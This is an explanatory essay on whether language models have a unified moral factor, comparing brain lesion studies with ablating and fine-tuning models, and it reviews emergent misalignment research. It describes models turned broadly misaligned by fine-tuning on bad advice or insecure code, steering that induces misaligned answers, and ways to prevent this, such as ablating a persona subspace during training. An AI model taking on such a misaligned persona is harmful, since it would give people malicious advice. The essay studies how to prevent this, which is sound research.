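Moral judgment may or may not be distinct from other evaluation in a model, regardless of whether honesty, fairness and care are distinct from one another. For example, a model could have a single moral variable that plays no part in judging manners. Or it might judge cruelty and bad manners with the same attention heads but detect cruelty and dishonesty with different neurons.

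The idea of a unified moral factor implies that the moral domains can't change separately, so it depends mainly on the second question. The first question affects what we should call such a factor. If the shared part of a model is also used to judge tents, hedges and statistics, "moral factor" is a misleading name, even if fine-tuning on harmful examples changes that part.

Ablation provides much less evidence on the second question. Liga and colleagues' moral pairs cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but their main ablation results treat these as one category, as do those of Cho and colleagues. Liga and colleagues did find 13 to 1,900 neurons per model that respond differently to moral pairs about care than to other moral pairs. They warn that such counts can't show whether the neurons are responding to a different moral standard or a different topic. Phrases about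 care mention children and patients more often than phrases about property do.

Liga and colleagues describe work by Yu and others that traced the domains of moral foundations theory inside 14 models, using directions and sparse autoencoder features, and compared moral content with social norms. Yu and others found moral content in directions and features, not in components dedicated to morality. They also used steering, which can show that a direction can influence an answer, but the model might not normally need that direction. Liga and colleagues also cite Reblitz-Richardson, who reports that the representations of different moral concepts share a common component.

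Moral domains with a common component could still be distinct, but they would be harder to separate by ablation. Suppose the directions for honesty and fairness have a similarity of 0.5. If an activation lies entirely along the fairness direction, removing the honesty direction lowers its fairness reading by 25%. With a similarity of 0.8, the reading falls by 64%. A researcher could leave the fairness reading unchanged by removing only the part of the honesty direction that is at right angles to fairness. For an activation entirely along the honesty direction, this would lower the honesty reading by 75% at a similarity of 0.5, but by only 36% at 0.8.

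To test how separate the two domains are, researchers would have to remove each direction in turn and measure judgments in both domains, using cases matched as closely as the two seatbelt cases. The brain lesion studies also lack a test of this kind.

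## What happens when ablation and fine-tuning are applied to the same model?

Most of the ablation and fine-tuning experiments described so far used different models, questions and measures, so their results could differ for reasons unrelated to the two procedures. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying both procedures to one model and scoring the answers in the same way. They can also ablate part of a model while fine-tuning it to test whether the training can cause broad misalignment without that part, which neither procedure can show alone. If the two procedures were interchangeable, blocking a structure in the model's activations should have nearly the same effect as blocking it in the changes to the model's weights.

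### A persona that exists before the harmful training

Researchers often find a misalignment direction by comparing a misaligned model with the original, so the direction may only reflect what the training did. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf instead looked for a direction in the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The model wrote an answer to a question, then read that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after an instruction describing the writer as careful and helpful. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four directions per subject that captured most of the difference. Together, these directions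 span a subspace that is a very small part of the residual stream, which has 5,120 numbers per token.

The persona subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across subjects (0.80), because formal writing is similar in medicine and in code. But the shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.18, so the persona is not mainly a writing style.

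### Ablating the persona during fine-tuning

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with a low-rank adapter. In one version of the training, an ablation removed the persona subspace from the activations h at three layers:

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

The columns of Q are up to four orthonormal persona directions. If Q has only one column, the ablation removes a single direction. Nadaf switched the ablation off before testing, so the results show what the model learned without the subspace, not how ablation affects a model that is already trained.

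| Intervention on the persona subspace | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ablation during fine-tuning** | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| **Ablation after fine-tuning** | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| **Addition to the original model** | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| **Removal from the weight gradient** | 26.7% | 26.6% | No test |

When Nadaf ablated the subspace during training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Nadaf again found no misaligned answers after removing the overlap between the persona directions and the direction for the model's usual assistant character, which suggests that the ablation did not work by disrupting that character.

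The random control is limited because four random directions carry on average only 4/5,120, or about 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, much less than the persona directions carry. It shows that removing four random directions does not prevent misalignment, but removing four other directions that the model uses heavily might.

Ablating the subspace in a model that was already misaligned removed only about a third of the misaligned answers. The training may have created other ways for the model to produce them, or ablation may be a weaker intervention at that stage. Either way, someone who had ablated only the finished model would have greatly underestimated how much the training depended on the subspace.

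Nadaf also added the main persona direction to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning. Misaligned answers made up 0.3% of the total when the added vector was 15% as long as a typical activation, and 45.4% when it was 30% as long. With longer vectors, most answers became incoherent.

### Blocking the weight changes instead

In another run, Nadaf left the activations unchanged and instead removed the persona directions from the gradient at every step, so training could not change the weights' output along those directions. This had no effect on misalignment. When Nadaf kept only the changes along the persona directions, misalignment fell to 11.5%. Much of the usual misalignment therefore seems to come from weight changes in other directions.

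For example, suppose a trainable weight w sets the activity of a unit u, a fixed connection passes 2u to the persona direction, and the model misbehaves more as the signal along that direction grows. If the input is 1 and training raises w from 0 to 1, the persona signal rises from 0 to 2. A filter that stops trained weights from writing along the persona direction doesn't prevent this, because w writes only to u. Ablating the direction in the activations during training removes the signal whatever its route. It also makes the gradient for w zero, since changing w no longer affects the output. So w stays at 0, and the model still behaves well when the ablation ends.

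The runs with gradient filters trained only two types of weight matrix, whereas the runs with activation ablation trained seven, so each result is best compared with its own control.

Nadaf also made three edits to finished weights, and none removed the persona selectively. One was meant to remove the model's own tendency to be a bad character while preserving its ability to portray one, but it harmed that ability at least as much as it reduced the tendency. Another deleted the persona component, which made up only 0.3% of the weight change in misaligned models. This did not reduce broad misalignment any more than it reduced the trained behaviour.

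The third edit cleared the persona directions from the outputs of six weight matrices in the original model. When Nadaf searched for the persona again, about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the cleared subspace. Matrices that the edit did not touch could still produce the same pattern, without the edited weights growing back. Adding the persona direction to the activations also started to shift the model towards misaligned answers at the same dose as before.

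All three edits used the same simple method to convert activation directions into weight changes, and a better method might work. The evidence is also less direct than in the main experiment, because Nadaf measured the probability the model assigned to certain fixed answers, not what it wrote.

A lesion destroys the brain's connections and signals together, but a model's weights and activations can be altered separately. In this model, ablating activations prevented misalignment and editing weights did not, even though ablating activations is less like a lesion. Someone who had tried only the weight edits might have concluded that the model had no persona to remove.

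### Did the trained behaviour survive?

After ordinary fine-tuning, 90% of the relevant answers from Nadaf's model contained the kind of bad financial advice it had learned. After fine-tuning with the persona subspace ablated, none did. This seriously limits the main result, because if the model never learned the bad advice, there was nothing to spread.

The disappearance is hard to interpret. The same alignment rating determines whether an answer counts as broadly misaligned and whether it counts as bad financial advice, so anything that makes all answers look better lowers both figures. Nadaf also did not test whether this model could still portray a bad character on request. The ablation may have removed the model's capacity to represent such characters.

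In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used a similar ablation but found that the trained behaviour largely survived. They trained a low-rank adapter on insecure code in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, and found a persona direction by comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones. Ablating this direction throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time after the persona ablation, compared with 10.4% after the random one.

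The two papers probably don't conflict. Giving reckless advice is part of being a reckless character, so removing the character could easily remove the advice, whereas a model can learn to leave out a security check without being any particular character. But Drake and Eberstadt's result comes from one training run per condition. They also report that the model wrote insecure code about 28% of the time after training without any ablation. If all three figures use the same measure, ablating any direction greatly reduced the skill, and ablating the persona reduced it only slightly more.

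Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report in *BLOCK-EM* that bad advice can survive too. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on one kind of harmful data at a time, mostly bad advice, and added a penalty to the loss whenever training pushed those features in the misaligned direction.

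| Study | Trained behaviour | Intervention during training | Broad misalignment | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadaf** | Risky financial advice | Ablate a subspace | 27.5% → 0.0% | 89% → 0% |
| **Drake and Eberstadt** | Insecure code | Ablate one direction | 4.4% → 1.6% | 10.4% → 8.0% |
| **Ustaomeroglu and Qu** | Six kinds of harmful data | Penalise selected features | Down 93% | Down 4% |

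The first two rows compare the persona ablation with a random one, and the third compares training with and without the penalty. Unlike an ablation, the penalty discourages a change without making it impossible. With much longer training, misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model, apparently through other features or layers. Training therefore normally produced misalignment through the penalized features, but could also produce it in other ways.

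Even so, this is good evidence that fine-tuning can have broad effects in a network where those effects can also be selectively prevented. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. With a few features held back during the same fine-tuning, the model still learned the bad advice but misbehaved very little on unrelated questions. As in the toy network with two outputs, a broad change after training did not mean that the behaviours were inseparable.

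### Directions from different harmful datasets

If every kind of harmful training raised the same moral factor, ablating the direction found after one kind should reduce the misalignment caused by another. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model that had been trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own persona direction while it answered reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left it at about 22%, and ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the misalignment either. They do not report how often the model still gave bad medical advice, so the experiment does not show whether it kept the behaviour it was trained on.

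Li and colleagues tested ablation on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction at one layer reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating a direction from another copy of the model, trained on insecure code, instead raised them to 15.28%.

The two directions were almost at right angles, so removing the second should have left the first largely intact. The increase suggests that the second direction carried something that restrained the medical model's misbehaviour, or that removing it disrupted later layers. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that both directions represent a single moral factor. It also fits Li and colleagues' other evidence that misalignment depends on the subject and format of the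 training data.

The personas may still share something. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from four harmful datasets, after correcting for the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The similarity was 0.27 between insecure code and bad medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so variation between runs does not fully explain the differences between datasets.

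Nadaf found much more agreement, with a similarity of 0.90 between the activation changes in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. But the measures differ, and the correction lowered the similarity between Drake and Eberstadt's financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. These results suggest that the personas share some structure, but don't show precisely how much.

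### Two ways of training on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on insecure code. The model gave broadly misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when trained with a low-rank adapter, but only 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The adapter moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so harmful content in the training data did not cause this reversal.

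Misalignment also varied with the adapter's rank, a measure of its size that counts the column-and-row pairs making up its change to each weight matrix. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The model tended to write more insecure code as the rank increased, though not at every step.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, but a small adapter does not, so training the adapter uses the existing persona instead. As evidence, they found that pushing the original model's activations towards the persona made insecure code easier for it to predict, while the same push made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. However, the push also helped the original model predict secure code about 70% as much as it helped with insecure code, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code.

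Nadaf found a similarly small difference in the 14-billion-weight model. The first training step on insecure code raised the model's preference for misaligned answers only about 7% more than a step on the same code presented as educational. A step on ordinary helpful conversations raised it more than either. If training does shift the model towards a bad persona, very little of that shift is visible in the first step.

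Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, so the method is not safe in general. Drake and Eberstadt also note that full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, and that low-rank training on this code caused little misalignment in smaller Qwen models at any rank. The contrast between the two methods may therefore be specific to one model and one dataset. But it still shows that the organisation of the original model's values does not determine how broad the change is, because both methods started from the same model and used the same data.

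Subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning can increase the misalignment it is meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Average misalignment over three training runs rose from 24% to 50%, whereas subtracting random directions did not increase it.

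The researchers think the training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose a persona signal of 2 fits the training examples best. If the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights must learn to produce 6, and the signal rises to 6 when the subtraction stops. Ablation instead holds the signal at 0 whatever the weights produce, so producing more doesn't improve the fit. Subtraction and ablation can therefore have opposite effects on what a model learns, although both seem to suppress the same direction.

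### Is the persona a module for morality?

The persona can reasonably be called a module in Sternberg's sense, meaning that it can be modified separately. Ablating it during low-rank training reduced broad misalignment but had little further effect on insecure coding. In Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning, the share of insecure code rose from 3% early in training to about 11% at the end, while broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75%. It therefore seems that playing a bad character and writing insecure code can be modified at least partly separately, though the effects are small and come from one family of models.

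But neither is a moral domain. Nadaf found the persona with descriptions that combined recklessness with harmfulness, and carelessness is not always a moral failing. The features that Vetter and colleagues identified in four models are also mixed. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation, but also for sarcasm and for the characters people use to get around a model's safety training. It weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant.

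Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the human-written documents that activated the persona features. This did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same documents did, probably because a story about a villain teaches the model about someone else, while an answer teaches it how to respond as the assistant. If so, the persona has more to do with which character the assistant is than with right and wrong.

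The effect of ablation also suggests that the persona subspace is not a module for morality. If it were, removing it should impair moral judgment or conduct, but removing it during training kept the model's conduct good. A model could lose the ability to play a villain and still tell cruelty from kindness, or play a villain well because it can tell them apart. These experiments measured how models behaved, not whether they could still judge other people's actions. They also combined many kinds of bad behaviour into one rate, so they do not show whether honesty and kindness, for example, could change separately.

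## What would be a fair test of modularity in people and models?

Whether a system appears modular can depend as much on the intervention as on the system. In one Qwen model, ablating a persona during training prevented broad misalignment, while filtering the weight changes had no effect. A test comparing people and models is therefore fair only if it would give the same result for a brain and a network with the same organisation.

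### Matching removal with removal

The simplest way to repair the disputed argument is to compare brain lesions with local ablation and leave out fine-tuning, but it is unclear what "local" means in a transformer. Sternberg cites simulations suggesting that networks may develop specialised sub-networks if learning favours short connections. In brains, long fibres take up space and use energy, which favours short connections, so neighbouring cells often do related work and one stroke can remove much of a function. The units in one layer of a transformer have no neighbours in this sense. A researcher could shuffle the units of a feed-forward block, along with their weights, without changing the network's behaviour, so ablating units 1 to 500 is no more like a stroke than ablating 500 units chosen at random.

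Researchers therefore usually choose which parts of a model to remove by what those parts do. They can search thousands of parts for one whose removal impairs one task and spares another, whereas neurologists have to study the limited patterns of damage that strokes cause, which follow the arteries. If 1,000 parts all affected two tasks equally, about 50 would still seem selective at the usual 5% threshold. For a fair comparison with patients, researchers have to test the chosen parts on new questions and compare them with random parts of equal size.

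Repeated magnetic pulses can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex, which resembles ablation more closely than a lesion does because researchers can compare the same person with and without the disruption. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes an experiment by Merabet and colleagues in which people felt patterns of raised dots and rated their roughness or spacing. Stimulating the brain's touch area impaired the ratings of roughness but hardly affected those of spacing, and stimulating the visual area did the reverse. However, the pulses act mainly on the brain's outer surface and can't easily reach the amygdala or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

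### Testing after recovery

Many patients take part in lesion studies years after their injury, so it may seem fairer to retrain an ablated model before testing it.

Ordinary text is a better choice for retraining than moral questions, because retraining on moral questions would be like coaching a patient for the test. As a control, an intact copy of the model should be trained on the same text.

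Suppose ablation lowers a model's accuracy on questions about honesty from 90% to 70%, and retraining raises it to 84%, while the intact copy improves to 92%. The deficit is 20 points before retraining and 8 points after. The first figure indicates how much the original network relied on the missing part, and the second indicates how much the rest of the network failed to relearn. The fairer figure to compare with patients depends on how long after their injury they were tested. A dissociation that appears only after retraining is weak evidence about the original organisation, because the retraining may have created it.

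### Fine-tuning under Sternberg's definition

Fine-tuning qualifies as a test under Sternberg's definition, but a lopsided one, because a broad change is much weaker evidence than a selective one.

Sleep-deprived people do worse on a wide range of tasks, and Dinges and Kribbs concluded in 1991 that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Sanders and colleagues instead varied the difficulty of different steps within a task, and found that lack of sleep affected how people identified a stimulus but not how they chose a response. Sternberg suggests that these conclusions conflict because every measurable task may include a perceptual step, in which case impairing perception alone would impair performance on all of them. Similarly, if fine-tuning changes only which character a model plays, its answers to every kind of moral question may change.

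Several interventions together can show that functions are separable even when none of them is selective. Sternberg describes a process with three modules and three manipulations, each of which changes two of the modules. If the modules were honesty, fairness and care, the results of three training sets might look like this.

| Training set | Honesty | Fairness | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
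| **B** | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| **C** | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |

Each of the three training sets changes more than one domain. But for any two domains, one set changes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. A researcher who recorded only that every set affects several domains would miss this pattern.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* comes close to applying Sternberg's test to harmful fine-tuning. It reports that models can learn a narrow harmful task on its own, but that the general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, is more stable and more efficient. To keep the change narrow, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

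total loss = loss on harmful examples + λ × KL.

The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on other kinds of prompt have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same research, adds that the general solution fits the harmful examples better even after allowing for the size of the weight change. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned.

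In these models, a harmful habit can change without the rest of the model's conduct, but the two tend to change together. Sternberg's definition concerns only whether they can change separately, and separate parts could still tend to change together under one training method. Someone who believes in a unified moral factor might reply that the tendency is what matters, and for a developer choosing training data it probably is. Fully demonstrating separability would also require the reverse result, in which training changed the model's general conduct but left, for instance, its medical advice sound.

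Sternberg warns that a non-significant result is not enough to show that something did not change, because a small or noisy study could miss a real effect. In one of his examples, making letters and digits harder to tell apart lengthened the time people took to select a hand by only 2.5 milliseconds. With six participants, the true effect could have been as large as 15 milliseconds. Even that is small compared with the 121 milliseconds produced by a confusing rule about which hand to use, so it is reasonable to call the effect negligible.

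*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011) objects that Sternberg works out what data two modules would produce, whereas researchers usually have the data and want to know whether there is more than one module. Nonlinear measures can make a single module look like two, as in a resource artefact.

Sternberg's modules also need not have a location. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, stresses that they are operations that take place over time, not components in space. Fine-tuning could therefore show that two moral functions are separately modifiable even if researchers could not remove just one of them by ablating part of the model.

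### Does narrow wrongdoing spread in people?

If fine-tuning is a form of learning, its human counterpart is moral learning, which is still missing from the comparison. No ethics committee would let researchers train people in one kind of wrongdoing for months, so most of the experimental evidence comes from short games.

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) had 55 people advise a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some blocks of 60 trials, participants stood to gain if the partner's estimate was too high. They exaggerated by about £7 on average when this cost the partner money and by about £13 when it benefited both. Participants hardly exaggerated when it would have cost them money.

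Self-serving lies grew over a block. The group's average exaggeration correlated with trial number at 0.66 when lying hurt the partner and 0.83 when it helped both people. Averaging over 55 people removes much of the individual variation, so these correlations overstate how steadily any one person's lies grew.

A second experiment, with 25 people, is more relevant to modularity because repetition changed one kind of dishonesty more than another. Lies that helped only the participant escalated, but lies that helped only the partner did not, although both kinds started at similar levels.

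Garrett and colleagues think lying escalates because people become desensitised to it. Among 25 participants in a brain scanner, regions linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less and less to a given amount of self-serving dishonesty. A larger fall in the response from one decision to the next predicted a larger increase in lying on the following one. If this explanation is right, how far dishonesty spreads should depend on which emotional responses fade, though the experiment did not test this. For example, someone who no longer feels uneasy about exaggerating may still feel terrible about hitting a person.

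The escalation may not be general. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people report private die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. Forty people each reported 90 rolls, and their average fell slightly from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. In a second experiment, 46 people showed no significant change over time, even when one random trial determined the payment, as it had for Garrett and colleagues. Participants in these experiments also had to remember strings of letters, and longer strings reduced lying, so these were not direct replications.

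Moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people stop applying their own moral standards, could also help wrongdoing spread. For instance, someone might decide that a lie hurts nobody. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that such justifications promote later wrongdoing mainly in people who have already done wrong. In its two-round deception game, 85% of players lied in the first round, and everyone who was honest in that round stayed honest in the second. Of those who lied, 68% sent the same message in the second round. The paper counts this as escalation, but "persistence" seems more accurate.

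Other people can also influence wrongdoing. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* found that people lied more with a partner than alone, and that more of them became dishonest as the collaboration continued. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* describes a "moral slippery slope", in which people in groups or organisations repeat and escalate their wrongdoing. In both cases, people do more of the same thing, whereas in emergent misalignment a model trained on code gives malicious advice about marriage.

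The wider literature on dishonesty also warrants caution. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated a low replication rate and a high proportion of missing studies. Of 61 articles with several statistics, 11 had results that looked too good to be true.

An older line of research asked whether the same people are honest in different situations. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. Honesty in one kind of situation was only weakly related to honesty in another, with a typical correlation of about 0.2. That sounds like evidence against a general trait of honesty, but single tests are noisy. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten tests will have a correlation of 0.71 with the average of ten others:

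(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

A common tendency can therefore exist even when any one act is hard to predict from another. Roger Burton's 1963 reanalysis of the children's results found a limited general factor. Such correlations show whether children who cheat in one setting also cheat in another, but they do not show whether teaching a child to cheat in one setting would make the child cheat elsewhere.

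Repetition may therefore increase self-serving lies in some settings, but none of these experiments measured whether people who had practised lying became crueller or less fair. So they provide no evidence that moral learning is narrower in people than in models.

### Are brains and models too different to compare?

A sceptic could say that no intervention allows a fair comparison, because a brain and a transformer have almost nothing in common physically. A stroke that kills 2% of the cortex has no equivalent in a model's weights, and a 20-point drop on a test may mean different things in a patient and in a model.

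This is a good reason not to compare effect sizes between people and models. But a double dissociation compares effects within one system, so researchers can look for one in patients and in a model without working out how much dead tissue corresponds to how many missing weights.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave the same language tests to people with long-term aphasia and to a damaged 13-billion-weight model that could process both text and pictures. They used the patients' data to build a method for predicting where a person's brain was damaged from the mix of errors, such as calling a sheep a "goat" (an error of meaning) or a "sheeb" (an error of sound). They then applied this method to the model's errors and compared the predicted lesion with the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors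 were most similar to the model's. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions.

However, the predicted lesion depends only on the mix of errors, so a list of invented answers with the same mix would produce the same prediction. The result therefore cannot show that the damaged layer performs the same function as the predicted brain region. Fridriksson and colleagues likewise say that the match does not imply a shared mechanism. They do show that people and models can take the same test and that researchers can score both the same way, which is enough for a comparison of dissociations.

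### A design for both systems

A fair study could start with two moral domains, such as honesty and cruelty, and non-moral controls, such as etiquette, prudence, grammar and arithmetic. People and models would read the same short pairs of actions and choose the better action in each. Liga and colleagues found that components look more specifically moral than they are when the control questions have a different format, so all the judgments of conduct should use the same sentence frames. Researchers should also write down how they would interpret each possible outcome before any model sees the new pairs, as Liga and colleagues did.

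Lesion studies have mostly measured judgment, while fine-tuning studies have mostly measured conduct. The new study should measure both in people and in models. It could test conduct, for instance, by letting a person or a model gain points by misreporting a number or making another player lose points.

Researchers would use half of the questions to find the parts of the model that matter most for each domain, and the other half for the test. They would also ablate random parts of the same size with similarly strong activations. For each ablation, they would use questions kept out of the final test to choose a severity that lowers the target-domain score by about 20 points, and they would look for patients with similarly moderate deficits. Very heavy damage is less useful because, as Thomas and colleagues found in their past-tense network, increasing damage reveals the resting activity of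 the system more than any specialisation.

The table gives invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for three possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Part removed | Drop on honesty | Drop on cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Double dissociation** | Part 1 | 20 | 2 |
| | Part 2 | 3 | 18 |
| **General deficit** | Part 1 | 20 | 19 |
| | Part 2 | 18 | 19 |
| **Honesty questions are harder** | Part 1 | 20 | 6 |
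| | Part 2 | 10 | 3 |

In the last outcome, the honesty questions are probably more sensitive to any damage, because removing either part harms honesty about three times as much as cruelty. Someone who removed only part 1 might instead think it was specialised for honesty. A standard interaction test could also be misleading. The gap between the two drops is 14 points for part 1 and 7 for part 2, and with enough questions that difference would be statistically significant, but it may only mean that removing part 1 did more damage overall. Shallice's method avoids this mistake by comparing the two cases on each task, and by that standard only the first outcome is a double dissociation.

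The researchers would also have to show that any damage to the supposedly spared domain was negligible. Suppose removing part 1 turns 6% of the answers about cruelty from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, a net drop of 2 points. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 8 points. With 1,000 questions, it runs from about 0 to 4. If the researchers had decided in advance to treat a drop of less than 5 points as negligible, only the longer test would support their claim. A model can answer 1,000 questions in minutes, but a patient would need many sessions, so researchers would probably have to combine results from several hospitals.

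In the model, researchers would repeat each ablation, replacing the part's output with zeros, its average output and its outputs on other inputs. The drops in performance will differ in size, but a double dissociation that appears with only one kind of replacement may be an artefact of it. They would also remove the two parts together, in case each can compensate for the loss of the other. Then they would retrain the ablated and intact models on the same ordinary text and test them again.

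The next stage is narrow fine-tuning. One copy of the original model would learn to give dishonest answers in one subject, another would learn cruel ones, and control copies would learn harmless answers. The training sets should match in format and answer length, since *An Emergent Mirage* found that differences in length can produce misleading results. At first, the training could change every weight. The researchers would then repeat it with the shared parts (those whose ablation harmed both domains) frozen, and again with random parts of equal size frozen. Freezing weights may not be enough, because training can still change the signals that a shared part receives from earlier layers. A stricter version would also hold that part's outputs at their original values during training.

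If freezing stops the spread, the researchers must check that the model still learned something, because if it never became dishonest, the result can't show whether dishonesty spreads. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* uses suitable criteria for a similar purpose. It tests whether a safeguard prevents broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind, and whether the model stays coherent and learns harmless tasks well.

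In the human part of this stage, researchers could randomly assign adults to play a game that rewards lying or the same game with rewards for accuracy. After several sessions, the participants would play seemingly unrelated games that measure fairness and willingness to harm others. The model's training should include ordinary conversations, to match the participants' ordinary lives between sessions. Varying the share of these conversations from none to nearly all would show how much they limit the spread from lying to other behavior.

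### Results for and against a unified moral factor

A unified moral factor governs conduct across moral domains, so it makes predictions about both stages.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| **Removing one part harms honesty and cruelty but spares etiquette and grammar, and no ablation separates the two moral domains** | For a unified moral factor |
| **Removing that part harms etiquette as much as morality** | For a general evaluator, which is broader than a moral factor |
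| **Honesty and cruelty doubly dissociate** | Against a unified moral factor |
| **Dishonest training increases lying more, and cruel training increases cruelty more** | Against a single factor as the only thing that changes |
| **Freezing the shared parts stops the spread, but the model still learns to lie** | For separate functions that share a stage |
| **Training spreads equally whichever parts are frozen** | Weakly for a unified moral factor, since the researchers may have frozen the wrong parts |

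A defender could fall back on the weaker claim that one factor explains most, but not all, of a model's moral conduct. That claim is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree, and people could have such a factor too. To support the original contrast, researchers would have to find a double dissociation between moral domains in patients and none in models after comparable removals.

Failing to find a dissociation in models would mean little unless the method could have found one. Researchers could check this by building small networks, some with separate parts for two tasks and others with a single shared part. Colleagues who don't know which is which would then try to tell them apart by ablation. If they couldn't, a failure to find separate moral parts in a large language model would not show that it has none.
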